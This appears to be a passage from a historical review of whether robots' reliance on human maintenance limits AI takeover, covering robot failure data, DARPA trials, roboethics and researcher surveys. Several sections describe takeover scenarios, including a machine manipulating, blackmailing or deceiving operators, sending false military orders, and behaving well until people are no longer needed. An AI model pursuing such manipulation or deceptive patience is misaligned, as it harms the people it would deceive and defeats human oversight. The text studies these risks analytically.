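Other engineers also found that robots needed people to keep them working. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) noted that unmanned vehicles needed many more repair technicians than manned ones. *Planning to Fail*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, described how teams of graduate students or engineers had to "coddle" a typical mobile robot for days before a short demonstration. Brooks mentioned in his 2014 Robohub essay that even the Roomba needed a person to empty its bin.

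The researchers wanted to help people design better robots and plan their projects, and none of these studies was about takeover. Their figures show convincingly that the mobile robots of the time depended on people, but they are not evidence about whether a very capable machine could persuade or force people to go on helping.

### Fukushima and the DARPA trials

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Radiation made parts of it deadly to people, so robots were badly needed. Yet about five weeks passed before two PackBots, made by Brooks's old company iRobot, entered the reactor buildings. They opened doors and measured radiation while people steered them from a safe distance. That October, a Japanese robot called Quince lost contact with its operators while inside one of the buildings, and they had to leave it there. People did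 most of the work of restoring power and cooling.

The disaster prompted DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, to hold a competition for rescue robots. For the trials, held at a motor racing track in Florida on 20 and 21 December 2013, DARPA set eight tasks, including climbing a ladder, opening doors and turning valves (DARPA, 2013). Sixteen teams took part. Each team could earn up to 32 points, including a bonus for each task its robot completed without human intervention, according to Hackaday's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials Wrap Up* (2013).

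The Japanese company SCHAFT won the 2013 DARPA trials with 27 points, and the next three teams got 20, 18 and 16 (Hetherington, *DARPA Trials 2013*, 2013). Half the teams scored 8 or less, and three scored nothing. The average score was just under 10, about 30% of the points available.

Some teams at the trials had only a few weeks to move from a simulation to a real robot, and one of them came second. NASA's humanoid robot Valkyrie was among those that scored zero, but IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* warned against dismissing it, because its builders were looking ahead to the finals. Gill Pratt, who ran the competition, told Communications of the ACM that the teams had done somewhat better than he expected. The top half of the teams had almost no hardware breakdowns, though two days of short tasks aren't directly comparable with years of field use.

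According to DARPA, operators controlled the robots from another location and saw only what the robots' sensors sent back. So the bonus for working without human intervention can't have meant working without an operator. Because the robots were remotely controlled, the trials are weak evidence of what they could do alone, but fairly good evidence that their bodies could do more than their software. If a person with only sensor data could guide SCHAFT's robot to 27 points, a program that planned as well as that person might have done the same with the same arms and legs. Some of what looked like a problem with the robots' hands was therefore a problem with their intelligence, which the safety writers assumed someone would solve.

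### Can robots keep one another running?

A simple calculation shows how reliable robots would have to be to maintain themselves. Suppose there is a fleet of 1,000 robots. The share in working order at any time is:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Carlson and Murphy's first study found that robots ran for an average of 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. The average robot was therefore out of service for more than 8 hours after each failure, and 12 hours is a reasonable guess. Availability is then 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%, so in a fleet of 1,000, 400 robots are working and 600 are under repair at any time. If each repair occupies one working robot for the full 12 hours, the fleet needs 600 robots to do repairs but has only 400.

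The fleet would do even worse, because the figure of 400 assumes outsiders do all the repairs. If the 400 working robots had to do the repairs themselves, about 50 of them would break down in the next hour, and they would complete only about 33 repairs. The number of working robots would halve roughly every 17 hours, leaving about one after six days.

Suppose a robot runs for time *F* between failures and takes time *R* to repair. The share of the fleet that is working is then *F* / (*F* + *R*), and the share under repair is *R* / (*F* + *R*). If each repair takes one robot, there are enough working robots to do the repairs only if *F* is at least as large as *R*. When the two are equal, half the robots spend all their time repairing the other half. If each repair takes two robots, *F* has to be at least twice *R*.

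With a repair time of 12 hours and one robot on each repair, the fleet would divide up as follows:

| Hours between failures | Working | Under repair | Free for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 600 | None (200 repairers short) |
| 12 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 28 | 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 48 | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 108 | 900 | 100 | 800 |

With the improved figures of 2004, the fleet would be slightly above break-even. At 24 hours between failures and 54% availability, the average robot is out of service for about 20 hours at a time. Of the 540 robots working, 80 would be free for other jobs while 460 were under repair.

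The calculation is too pessimistic if a broken robot spends much of its time waiting for a spare part, since no robot is repairing it then. If only 3 of the 12 hours are hands-on work, the 400 working robots still have 50 failures an hour, but repairs occupy only 150 of them, which leaves 250 free. So a robot has to run for more hours between failures than the number of robot-hours needed to repair it, however long it waits for parts.

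In other ways the calculation is much too generous. It assumes that robots can do the repairs, but the robots in these studies relied on people for that. It also assumes that spare parts are free and that repair work is no riskier than other work. In *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu criticized an earlier model for ignoring how repairs affect the robot that makes them, which delays its own task and becomes more likely to fail.

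They worked out an example for Mars, where no technician could help. Two robots had to survive a six-day journey, and the planners wanted a 99.999% chance of success:

- Two robots that nobody could repair had a 99.676% chance.
- With a third robot as a spare, the chance that at least two would survive was 99.9992%.
- With two robots that could repair each other and one spare module, it was 99.9994%.

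Spare parts therefore worked slightly better than a spare robot, and they would be much cheaper to send to Mars. But Stancliff and colleagues assumed that robots could already do such repairs, and that a single spare could replace any failed part. They also assumed that the robots' parts would run for at least 30,000 hours before failing, thousands of times longer than the robots in Carlson and Murphy's first study ran. Even under these assumptions, the robots would use up their only spare in one repair, and the next would have to come from a factory on Earth.

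Singer's condition also included reproduction, which is harder still. A robot that can replace a motor can't necessarily make one, which takes copper, magnets and machine tools. To keep their numbers up, robots have to build at least one replacement each before they wear out. If a robot lasts 10,000 hours, building a new one has to take less than 10,000 hours of robot labour, including a share of the mining, chip-making and power generation. No fleet of robots was close to doing all this in 2014.

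### People as the machine's hands

A machine might not need to do any of this if people did it instead. After listing his conditions, Singer wrote that a superintelligent machine would find a way around each of them, as Skynet, the computer in *Terminator*, did by manipulating and blackmailing people. He told TechRadar's *When are the metal ones coming for me?* that such a machine might email false orders to military units. Munroe similarly noted that people have to turn the keys to launch nuclear weapons, but the computers that inform those people could deceive them.

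The safety writers' idea of a machine that hires people is another form of this reply, which also appeared outside their circle. In *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 discussion on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter objected that robot overlords would need people to assemble their hardware, but added that this would last only until the machines convinced people to build robots.

This reply seriously weakens the claim that a ruler has to be self-sufficient, since no human ruler ever has been. A dictator doesn't grow food or repair power stations, but can stay in power for decades if the people who do these jobs can't organise to refuse. Workers who depend on their wages, or who fear what will happen if they are the only ones to stop, may keep maintaining a system that most of them would like to end. If applied to human rulers, Singer's stricter wording, that robots must have "eliminated any dependence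 on humans", would imply that no dictator has ever taken over a country.

The comparison has limits, because a dictator can usually rely on people who share the gains and expect to be treated as allies. A machine would have to win similar support or conceal its actions from almost everyone involved. It would also be more vulnerable than a dictator, in some respects, to people refusing to cooperate, because the few hundred people who run a power grid could switch it off even if millions of others were willing to serve it, unless it had copies elsewhere.

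The strength of the objection depends on what the machine is trying to do. If killing people is its goal or a side effect of its plan, it will lose its workforce, so it first needs robots that can replace them. The objection is strong against stories in which a program with no robots wipes out humanity within days and then carries on with its plans. It is much weaker against a takeover in which people survive and keep working but no longer decide anything important.

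Singer ended his article with something like this second possibility. He thought *The Matrix* was a better guide than *Terminator* because people already lived surrounded by technology that they barely noticed or understood. He asked why machines would need to plot a takeover "when we already can't do anything important without them". People who depend on machines can still choose how to use them, so dependence alone isn't a takeover. But it does show that people and machines depend on each other. People might hesitate to stop a dangerous machine if they had to switch off the ones that ran their hospitals and food supply to do it.

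### Seizing control and keeping it

Even if robots couldn't sustain themselves for long, they might seize control for a while. How long they lasted would depend heavily on the kind of machine. If 1,000 robots fail every 8 hours on average and nobody repairs them, only about 50 will still be working a day later. Factory arms fail far less often. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reported that manufacturers claimed 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, but Sickler, who sold robot software, was sceptical of these numbers. If the lowest figure were right, about 800 of 1,000 arms would still be working after a year without repairs.

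These arms worked in prepared surroundings, presumably with steady power and regular maintenance, while Carlson and Murphy's robots operated in rubble and mud with bad radio links. The field data therefore don't show that machines in general are fragile. A takeover that began in factories and data centres would have more time than one that depended on robots walking down the street. But someone would still have to keep the electricity on, and repair work at a power station often requires the kind of mobile robot that failed most.

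A short loss of control is much easier to imagine than a takeover. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an unmanned Fire Scout helicopter over Maryland. It was supposed to return to its starting point, but it flew towards Washington for half an hour before its operators regained control. The failure was an accident rather than a takeover, since the helicopter had no plan and would eventually have run out of fuel.

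A brief takeover could still do permanent harm. In Munroe's story, the machines might start a nuclear war by lying to the people who launch the missiles, which takes almost no robotics. He thought that machines hoping to rule afterwards would have a reason to avoid this, because nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics, and computers tend to be in the same places as people. But a machine that didn't care about surviving, or that misjudged the consequences, could cause a catastrophe without ever gaining lasting control.

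A machine that understood that it depended on people would also have good reason to delay a takeover. If Omohundro was right that capable machines would have reasons to protect themselves, one that still needed people would have reasons to keep them cooperative. It might behave well for years while people built more robots. Good behaviour in that period would be poor evidence of what it would do once it could manage without them.

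### Robots that people were building anyway

If the infrastructure objection is right, machines can't take over until they can look after themselves, which delays the danger but doesn't rule it out. Singer's own book, *Wired for War*, showed that governments and companies were working hard to shorten the delay. Singer reported that the number of robots in people's homes had doubled to 4.1 million between 2004 and 2007, and that Toyota planned to automate all its factories. Congress wanted a third of the Army's ground combat vehicles to be driverless by 2015. These people wanted clean floors, cheaper cars and fewer dead soldiers, and weren't trying to help machines take over.

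The delay would still be useful. People could study more capable programs while they could still cut off the power, and they could watch for progress that is fairly easy to measure, such as whether robots can repair one another. The objection is more helpful than Brooks's estimate of "centuries" because it identifies abilities that people can test. But anyone who relies on it has to keep checking whether it still holds, since the fact that robots performed very badly in 2013 is little evidence of how they would perform a decade later.

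Researchers still regarded the physical side of AI as unfinished in late 2026. On 11 November, Robohub announced a new report that listed embodied AI among the most inspiring open grand challenges. The report came from AI100, the hundred-year study that grew out of the AAAI panel. Two days later, Robohub posted a podcast episode about getting robots to work reliably in places where failures are dangerous. Both suggest that dexterity and independence were still hard enough to be major research goals. Neither shows how long the best robots could run without help or how much of a power station they could repair.

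## What roboethics and human-robot interaction research counted as a risk

Singer had to ask roboticists what they thought of a robot revolt. From 2004, roboticists also held their own meetings about the harm their machines might do, where they chose the topics. In the papers from these meetings, takeover appears mostly in the introductions, as a fear other people had.

### From Sanremo to Genoa

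Gianmarco Veruggio, the engineer who coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, ran Scuola di Robotica, an organisation in Genoa. In January 2004 it held the First International Symposium on Roboethics in Sanremo, together with a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists attended as well as roboticists. The same year, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society set up a technical committee on roboethics, whose three members included Ron Arkin. The committee organised a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005 at ICRA, a large annual robotics conference, and more followed at ICRA in 2007 and 2009.

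In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) reminded the Barcelona workshop that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced ethical questions only after events that shocked the public. He wanted roboticists to start sooner. He quoted a warning from Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and Nobel laureate, about intelligent robots that could copy themselves without control, and he cited Bill Joy's essay in *Wired*. Veruggio called such questions "plausible and justified", although he thought people sometimes put them very dramatically.

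He then listed the fields where he thought robots could cause the most trouble: employment, people's dependence on household robots, medicine, patents that might make robots too expensive for many people, war and terrorism, and legal responsibility for what robots do. He left out self-copying robots without arguing that Rotblat or Joy was wrong. His paper was a four-page abstract, so he may have lacked space, but a much longer document from the following year has the same omission.

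EURON, a network of European robotics researchers, paid for the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006). In July 2006, the roadmap set out the results of a meeting held in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March. More than fifty scientists and technologists contributed to the roadmap.

### Ten years ahead

The contributors limited themselves to the next ten years, although EURON's own plan for robotics research looked twenty years ahead. They thought it was too early to discuss robots with human qualities such as consciousness, free will and emotions, so they also did not consider whether robots might deserve rights. They addressed the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, rather than any ethics a robot might have.

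They postponed these subjects on grounds of timing. They did not argue that a machine needs a body to be intelligent, or that robots would always need people to repair them. They expected a great deal from robots eventually. They described a robot that could match "and even surpass" human intelligence as one of the field's most ambitious aims, and forecast that in this century people would live alongside "the first alien intelligence" they had ever met.

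A time limit is a reasonable way to get fifty people to finish a document, and nobody had built such a robot by 2016. But a limit works badly for problems that take a long time to solve. If people need fifteen years to learn how to control a new kind of machine, a committee that looks only ten years ahead will start five years too late.

The contributors explicitly postponed free will and consciousness, but not takeover. Anyone who thought, as Brooks did in 2014, that a dangerous machine would need intentions of its own could assume that postponing those two subjects dealt with takeover too. The safety writers thought a machine could take over without free will or consciousness, so in their view the contributors had overlooked the most important question.

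The contributors did record a wide range of opinions about what a robot is:

- Many people regarded robots as nothing but machines, which would never have free will or more autonomy than their designers gave them. On this view, roboethics is ordinary engineering ethics.
- José María Galván, a theologian, thought that technology is part of what separates people from animals, so robots have an ethical dimension as extensions of human powers.
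- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher, thought that robots and software could count as moral agents because they can do good or evil, even if they have no mental states.
- J. Storrs Hall thought that robots would become a new species, better than people both intellectually and morally.

Floridi's view could have helped the safety writers, because if a machine can do evil without a mind, a robot's lack of free will doesn't show that it is safe. But Floridi was defining moral agency, and the contributors didn't use his idea to assess how dangerous a robot might be.

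Hall, who worked at the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, predicted a form of succession. He argued, in a passage Veruggio had quoted in Barcelona, that if people can create machines morally better than themselves, they have a duty to do so, because those machines would take better care of everything people value. This argument depends on whether people can build such machines. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought that giving a machine human values would be very hard, and a machine that only seemed morally superior could be a disaster. The contributors summarised Hall's view in a few lines and did not discuss how anyone would distinguish a morally superior machine from one that only seemed so.

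They had at least some contact with the pessimists' writing. Their reading list includes Joy's essay, an article by Moravec on when computers would match the brain, and a 2003 paper by Bostrom on the ethics of advanced AI, so whoever compiled it knew that the argument existed. The list is little evidence of how many of the fifty contributors had read the argument.

When the journal article *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, December 2006) discusses robot rebellion directly, it treats the idea as a subject for literature. Under the heading "From Myth to Science Fiction", it says that rebellious machines recur in European stories but not in Japanese mythology, where machines are always friendly, and it proposes analysing the difference. This comparison may help explain why Europeans are more afraid of robots, but it does not show whether their fear is justified.

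Other articles in the same journal issue make the cultural contrast less clear. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), a survey of the field, reprinted their abstracts. Stefan Krebs examined ethical conflicts between humans and robots in Japanese comics, including *Astro Boy*. Brian Duffy, who wrote about social robots, mentioned the fear that machines would cause humanity's extinction once they crossed the boundary between human and machine, then discussed how humans and machines differ.

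### Robots that surprise their makers

Most of the problems the contributors listed were much closer to everyday life. They worried that factory robots would take people's jobs, that surgical robots would break down during operations, and that children would confuse robot toys with living things. For outdoor robots, they even listed a "threat to all the other forms of life on the planet", but alongside the overexploitation of natural resources, so they were probably thinking of what people would do with robots.

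They also worried about losing control of robots in a limited sense. They expected robots to learn from experience and so behave in ways their designers couldn't predict. They divided robotics into eight areas and listed unpredictability as a problem in four.

| Area | Problems of control | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behaviour; criminals who tamper with the robot | Let operators limit its autonomy; fit a recorder like an aircraft's black box; give each robot a serial number |
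| Household robots and intelligent homes | Unpredictable behaviour caused by machine learning | Update safety and security standards |
| Networks and teams of robots | Unpredictable behaviour by the team; hackers | Update standards for coping with faults |
| Military robots | Unpredictable behaviour caused by machine learning; battlefields too complex for the robot | Hold a public debate; set up groups to work on compliance with international rules |

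Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini examined learning robots in the same journal issue as Krebs and Duffy. A learning robot works out its own rule from examples, and nobody can be certain that the rule will be right in new cases. Testing only partly removes this uncertainty. Suppose a kitchen robot learns to tell rubbish from things worth keeping, and engineers test it on 1,000 new objects without finding a mistake. Its true error rate could still be 0.3%, since a robot with that error rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. At that rate, a robot sorting 200 objects a day would make about four mistakes a week. Even this estimate assumes that the objects in people's kitchens resemble the ones in the test.

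Marino and Tamburrini discussed who should be held responsible when a learning robot causes damage. This is a serious legal problem because the manufacturer may not have been careless and the owner may have been unable to foresee the accident.

The Genoa document recommended that operators be able to limit a humanoid's autonomy whenever nobody could guarantee its correct behaviour. Nobody can ever guarantee this for a learning robot, so in practice someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The recommendation also assumes that the operator will notice the problem and that the robot won't interfere with the controls. Those assumptions were reasonable for the robots of 2006, but neither would be safe for a machine like Omohundro's chess robot.

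The kitchen robot's mistakes are unpredictable and scattered, and each does a little harm. The safety writers were afraid of machines whose actions would also be unpredictable but would all help to bring about the same result. Similarly, someone playing against a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win.

The contributors listed as a benefit that a team of networked robots could keep working after losing most of its members. This would be a great help in searching a collapsed building, but it would worry a safety writer because it would also make the team hard to stop. The contributors named hackers and invasions of privacy among the dangers of robot networks, but not the difficulty of switching one off.

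### What "long-term" meant

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui listened to two days of debate at Sanremo and identified three attitudes to ethics. Veruggio, in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a paper for a 2006 conference on humanoid robots, described them as attitudes within the robotics community:

- Some people had no interest in ethics. They considered their work strictly technical and felt no social or moral responsibility for it.
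- Some were interested in short-term questions, such as whether robots would respect social conventions or help elderly people.
- Some were interested in long-term questions, such as the digital divide, meaning unequal access to technology between rich and poor countries or between young and old. They wondered whether rich countries should develop robotics differently to make it more useful to poor ones.

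The long-term group worried about the digital divide, rather than the superintelligence or human extinction that a reader of Bostrom might expect. The digital divide already existed in 2004, so "long-term" had little to do with dates. In Veruggio's fuller account, given in Barcelona, Cerqui criticized the short-term group for judging robots by the current values of industrialised countries. She thought the long-term group was implicitly asking what robotics was for.

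Cerqui's categories usefully describe the debate but can't replace a survey, because Veruggio's accounts don't record how many people held each view. People who attended a roboethics symposium were probably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues, so if takeover didn't stand out as a long-term concern among them, it probably wasn't a major topic in the rest of the field. However, a summary this short could easily have left out a minority who worried about it.

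### Rules for people

Later writers on robot ethics also concentrated on what people should do. The philosopher Capurro thought that questions about current interactions between humans and robots were less ambitious in theory but more important in practice than the question of whether anyone could create a moral machine.

In "Beyond Asimov" (2009), Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacements for science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves when this doesn't conflict with the other laws. Murphy had studied robot breakdowns with Carlson and knew how far real robots were from being able to follow such laws. Murphy and Woods's first law applies to people, who should not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards. Their other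 laws require robots to respond to people according to their roles, and to have enough autonomy to protect themselves as long as they can transfer control smoothly.

This condition on self-protection is the closest Murphy and Woods come to the early AI safety argument about a machine that works out for itself why it should avoid being switched off. But they were dealing with practical problems, such as a robot that gets into trouble and suddenly hands control to an operator who isn't ready.

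In 2010 the British research council EPSRC convened a group that wrote five principles of robotics. Its members included Winfield, who would tell *Guardian* readers in 2014 not to worry about takeover. The principles describe robots as tools and manufactured products, and hold humans responsible for what robots do. This is a good legal rule because it prevents a company from blaming its robot for an accident, but being responsible for a machine doesn't give someone the ability to control it.

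The collection *Robot Ethics* (2011) had sections on programming, war, law, sex, medical care and robot rights. In 2014 Laurel Riek and Don Howard proposed a code of ethics for human-robot interaction (HRI), based on the dignity of the people robots serve. They wanted robots to be predictable and, where reasonable, to have obvious kill switches. HRI researchers had to think about the patients and robots of their time, and a kill switch would protect a patient from a faulty care robot.

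Roboticists eventually included risks closer to takeover in such documents. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum et al., 2025) mentioned loss of control and misaligned values as long-term risks from AI with abilities comparable to or beyond those of humans. It attributed these concerns to the wider AI research and policy communities, and distinguished them from the physical and operational safety that roboticists traditionally studied. But it said both kinds of safety had a common foundation, because an intelligent system should act predictably and in line with human values whether or not it has a body. The 2006 document had also called for predictable robots, but hadn't connected this with machines more intelligent than people.

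### Weapons that choose their own targets

Roboticists argued about loss of control most directly when discussing armed robots. In 2006 the EURON contributors listed unemotional behaviour as a benefit of military robots, since it might make them more ethical than human soldiers. They also wanted researchers on military projects to watch for "potential threats to humankind", but didn't explain what these might be.

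Georgia Tech's *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, an essay evidently by Arkin, begins with Joy's call to stop robotics research and with Moravec, who had forecast humanity's replacement "somewhat gleefully". The essay then turns to whether a robot should be able to pull the trigger on its own, and whether robot soldiers could be more humane than people if engineers made sure they followed the laws of war. Arkin's laboratory was studying both questions for the US Army.

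Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each lethal action before the weapon fires. The robot may fire only if its mission requires the attack and none of its rules forbids it. He thought such a robot might behave better than a frightened soldier, partly because it wouldn't need to protect itself. It could hold its fire until it was sure of its target, even if waiting meant the enemy destroyed it.

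Arkin treated a machine's lack of self-preservation as something engineers could choose, whereas Omohundro expected capable machines to protect themselves by default. Arkin's ethical governor also works only if the rest of the robot doesn't look for ways around it. This was a safe assumption for the machines he had in mind, which couldn't redesign themselves.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, had the more immediate objection that no robot could reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or recognise a soldier who was trying to surrender. A robot that can't identify civilians can't reliably follow a rule against shooting them. Nobody knew how to program a robot to judge whether an attack would kill too many civilians to be justified, either. Sharkey began warning the public about autonomous weapons in 2007, the same year Brooks suggested new rules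 in the Geneva Conventions. In 2009 he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

Brooks found it reassuring that his factory robot had no concept of a person, while Sharkey found the same limitation alarming in an armed robot. A roboticist could therefore consistently dismiss takeover and fear military robots, in both cases because robots understood so little.

Letting a robot choose its targets is also a much smaller loss of control than an AI takeover. A government that does this gives up control over individual killings, but it can normally take the robot out of service. Withdrawing it would be harder if the government's enemies had similar weapons that reacted faster than humans, because the first army to put people back in charge might lose.

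Arkin came closer to describing a takeover when he discussed work. If the cost of labour fell almost to zero, he wrote, the result might be leisure and wealth for everyone, or a world in which "people can no longer function without these machines at all". He presented this as an extreme possibility and did not estimate how likely it was. Like Singer, he described people becoming dependent on machines without the machines having to fight them.

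### Making robots look harmless

Human-robot interaction researchers had a practical reason to think about killer robots, because people who are afraid of a robot won't want it in their homes. In February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a declaration that future robots would live alongside people and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also called for the "promotion of public acceptability of robots" through better standards and the adoption of robots by public organisations.

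The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson did fieldwork in MIT's robot laboratories in 2003 and 2004. In *Challenging Sociality* (2018), she recalled that she first encountered there the idea that a machine could be a companion, a friend or a therapist. The play that introduced the word "robot" in 1920 portrayed robots as workers who rebelled. Richardson's *An Anthropology of Robots and AI: Annihilation Anxiety and Machines* followed the change from this worker robot to the "social" robot of the 2000s.

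Fear of destructive robots influenced how researchers designed friendly ones. CASTAC's *Making Companion Species at a Robotics Lab*, a post on an anthropology blog, quotes Richardson's finding that the image of robots in films such as *The Terminator* led American researchers to manage their machines' human qualities carefully, and often to minimise them. The researchers didn't want to remind people of destructive robots. According to the post, designers often make social robots look like children, with large, animated eyes, so that even the roboticists treat them as something to look after.

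Richardson had described related practices in 2010. *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling* (Roderick, 2024) quotes her argument that "disabling techniques" create new similarities and differences between humans and machines. Richardson's conference paper *Partial artefacts* describes the same MIT laboratories as theatrical spaces where researchers acted out their fantasies about robots and used their own bodies to plan the designs.

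Making robots look like children is good evidence that roboticists took the public's fear of robots seriously, but it doesn't show that they shared it. There are other reasons to make a robot look like a child. People don't expect much from a baby and are happy to teach it, which suits a machine that can do very little. Large eyes also make a robot more appealing without making it easier to control, so they wouldn't help if the fear were justified.

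A friendly appearance could even add to the danger. Arkin, who had helped Sony develop its robot dog AIBO, worried about robots that use models of human psychology to play on people's emotions without their noticing. The Genoa document said that humanoids could be "an extraordinary tool used to control human beings" well before they became conscious. These concerns were close to the safety writers' worry about manipulation, but Arkin was thinking mainly of elderly people who might lose touch with reality, and the word "tool" implies that a person is using the robot.

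In a 2013 discussion published as University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts*, Richardson pointed out that no robots had ever risen up against humans, and suggested that people's fear of machines revealed more about their fear of each other than about machines. She was equally critical of the enthusiasts in *The truth is no stranger than fiction when it comes to robots* (Richardson, 2013). She thought that researchers who promised to upload human minds into machines were borrowing from fantasy while claiming to be scientific. By her account, fiction had influenced the hopes for robots as well as the fears, so its influence is no particular reason to side with the people who were not afraid.

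Daniel Wolpert, a professor in Cambridge's engineering department who studied how the brain controls movement, took the fear more seriously in the same discussion. He considered movement central to all human activity and said that no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old. He also said it would be "highly ambitious" to expect a machine with nearly human creative intelligence within fifty years. He still thought it reasonable to be concerned that robots might one day become more intelligent than people and build robots more advanced than themselves.

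In *#AskRobotics*, Matthew Howard (2014), a lecturer at King's College London, blamed people's fear of robots on Hollywood films and poorly informed media reports. He said real robots were far less capable than humans and many animals and insects. This doesn't answer Wolpert, whose concern was about future robots.

Howard's answer is easy to understand from inside a laboratory. Xu and Hauser (2024), in *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, reported on a year of observing robotics engineers at an American university, whose projects included a humanoid robot. They found that the robot was often helpless and the engineers looked after it much as nurses look after a patient. The engineers helped it cook instant noodles by opening the packet in advance and carrying the water. In the demonstration video, they stayed out of sight until the robot had finished cooking. This was a decade after Howard wrote,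 but if earlier laboratories worked similarly, roboticists would have seen how much help their machines needed, while the public saw only the finished performance.

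## What machine learning researchers thought

Machine learning researchers' opinions on AI takeover ranged from ridicule to real alarm, and many researchers weren't worried. Roboticists who had to open a packet of noodles for their robot had an obvious reason to doubt that it would take over. Most machine learning researchers didn't work with robots, so frustration with hardware probably doesn't explain why many of them were also unworried.

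Peter Norvig at Google was one of the calmer researchers. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement*, a blog post from the day of his 2007 Singularity Summit talk, he had searched Google Scholar for papers containing "AI" and "unlike previous". He found that researchers had been claiming novelty in much the same way since 1968, and concluded that AI was not on the verge of a major discovery. However, the search measured how researchers promote their work, which might not change even if the work got much better.

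Norvig also listed what a general AI would need, chiefly a way to reason about uncertain facts, a way to break problems into levels, and efficient learning from large amounts of data. Nothing on his list requires manual dexterity, whereas the list Brooks published a year later included the dexterity of a six-year-old. They emphasised very different abilities, but both expected the same gradual change. Norvig told the audience that the singularity would be "a period, not a point", which is almost the title of Brooks's talk at the same event.

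### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz commissioned the 25-member AAAI panel while he was the society's president. In the panel's published remit, Horvitz and Selman cited Good's writing on the intelligence explosion and asked members to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

At least five panel members had worked with robots: Thrun, Ng, Veloso, Stone and Alan Mackworth, an early promoter of robot soccer. None of them chaired any of the panel's three groups. David McAllester, who worked on the theory of machine learning, chaired the group on pace and control. None of the five is among the eight people listed for the July session on the panel's findings in the programme of IJCAI (2009), a large international AI conference. So roboticists seem unlikely to have set the panel's tone. They may have influenced the discussion, but Horvitz and Selman didn't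 attribute opinions to individual members in their interim report.

The group on pace and control wanted to share with the public "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but the chairs never explained that rationale. The best clue is their comparison with a 1975 meeting, also at Asilomar, where molecular biologists discussed combining DNA from different organisms. The biologists had faced a rush of new techniques and had recently halted some of their own research. AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. The panel was apparently comfortable because AI wasn't advancing very fast. Its chairs didn't mention any need for machines to have bodies, or to repair and power themselves.

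Slow progress would stop being reassuring if it sped up. Some members also doubted that anyone had defined "intelligence explosion" well enough, and wanted technical work on the different forms it might take and how likely each was. That was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's plan to tell people how unlikely such outcomes were.

The panel's remit also included the timing of future AI successes, but the interim report contains no dates. One of the three groups, originally titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances", seems to have become a group on short-term challenges. Its members imagined malicious software that would study people and organisations for a long time and then secretly act against them. The safety writers feared a similarly deceptive program, but the panel expected criminals or a hostile government to be behind it. The group also recommended research on machines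 that could explain their goals and hand control back to people smoothly.

### Thirty-six people who answered an email

According to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed academics and other researchers about the risks of AI and published their replies between 2011 and 2013. He told them that he was not a journalist and had no formal academic ties. Some of the 36 people on LessWrong's list of interviews are machine learning researchers, but the list also includes logicians, the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

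In June 2011 Kruel reported that most of the experts he had written to hadn't replied. Others wrote back only to decline. One explained, "I am a roboticist and not a futurist", and said they generally tried to avoid speculation. If many roboticists felt that way, it would explain much of their silence. Another expert thought AI was stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein came along, and preferred to leave discussion of its effects to science fiction writers.

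Kruel asked most people by what year they thought human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. He also asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, meaning an AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. This second question was conditional on such an AI existing, so it was separate from the question about dates. The wording varied slightly from person to person.

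| Person | Field | Human-level AI (10%, 50%, 90%) | Extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer | Robotics | 2032, 2052, 2072 | Under 1% |
| Michael Littman | Reinforcement learning | 2050, 2062, 2112 | "Epsilon" (next to nothing) |
| Tim Finin | Knowledge representation and software agents | In 20, 100 and 200 years | 0.1% |
| Pat Hayes | Logic and knowledge representation | Rejected the question | Zero |
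| Shane Legg | Machine learning theory | 2018, 2028, 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | No dates given | "Low for the next few months" |

Only Littman, Legg and Schmidhuber were machine learning researchers, and they disagreed with one another more than Littman disagreed with Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories. Rohrer's date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was ten years earlier than Littman's, and his date for a 90% chance was forty years earlier. He called his answers guesses. He thought a robot that learned from its experience in a complex, unstructured environment would be an important milestone, and might mean that human-level AI was twenty years away. He thought extinction very unlikely but didn't explain why.

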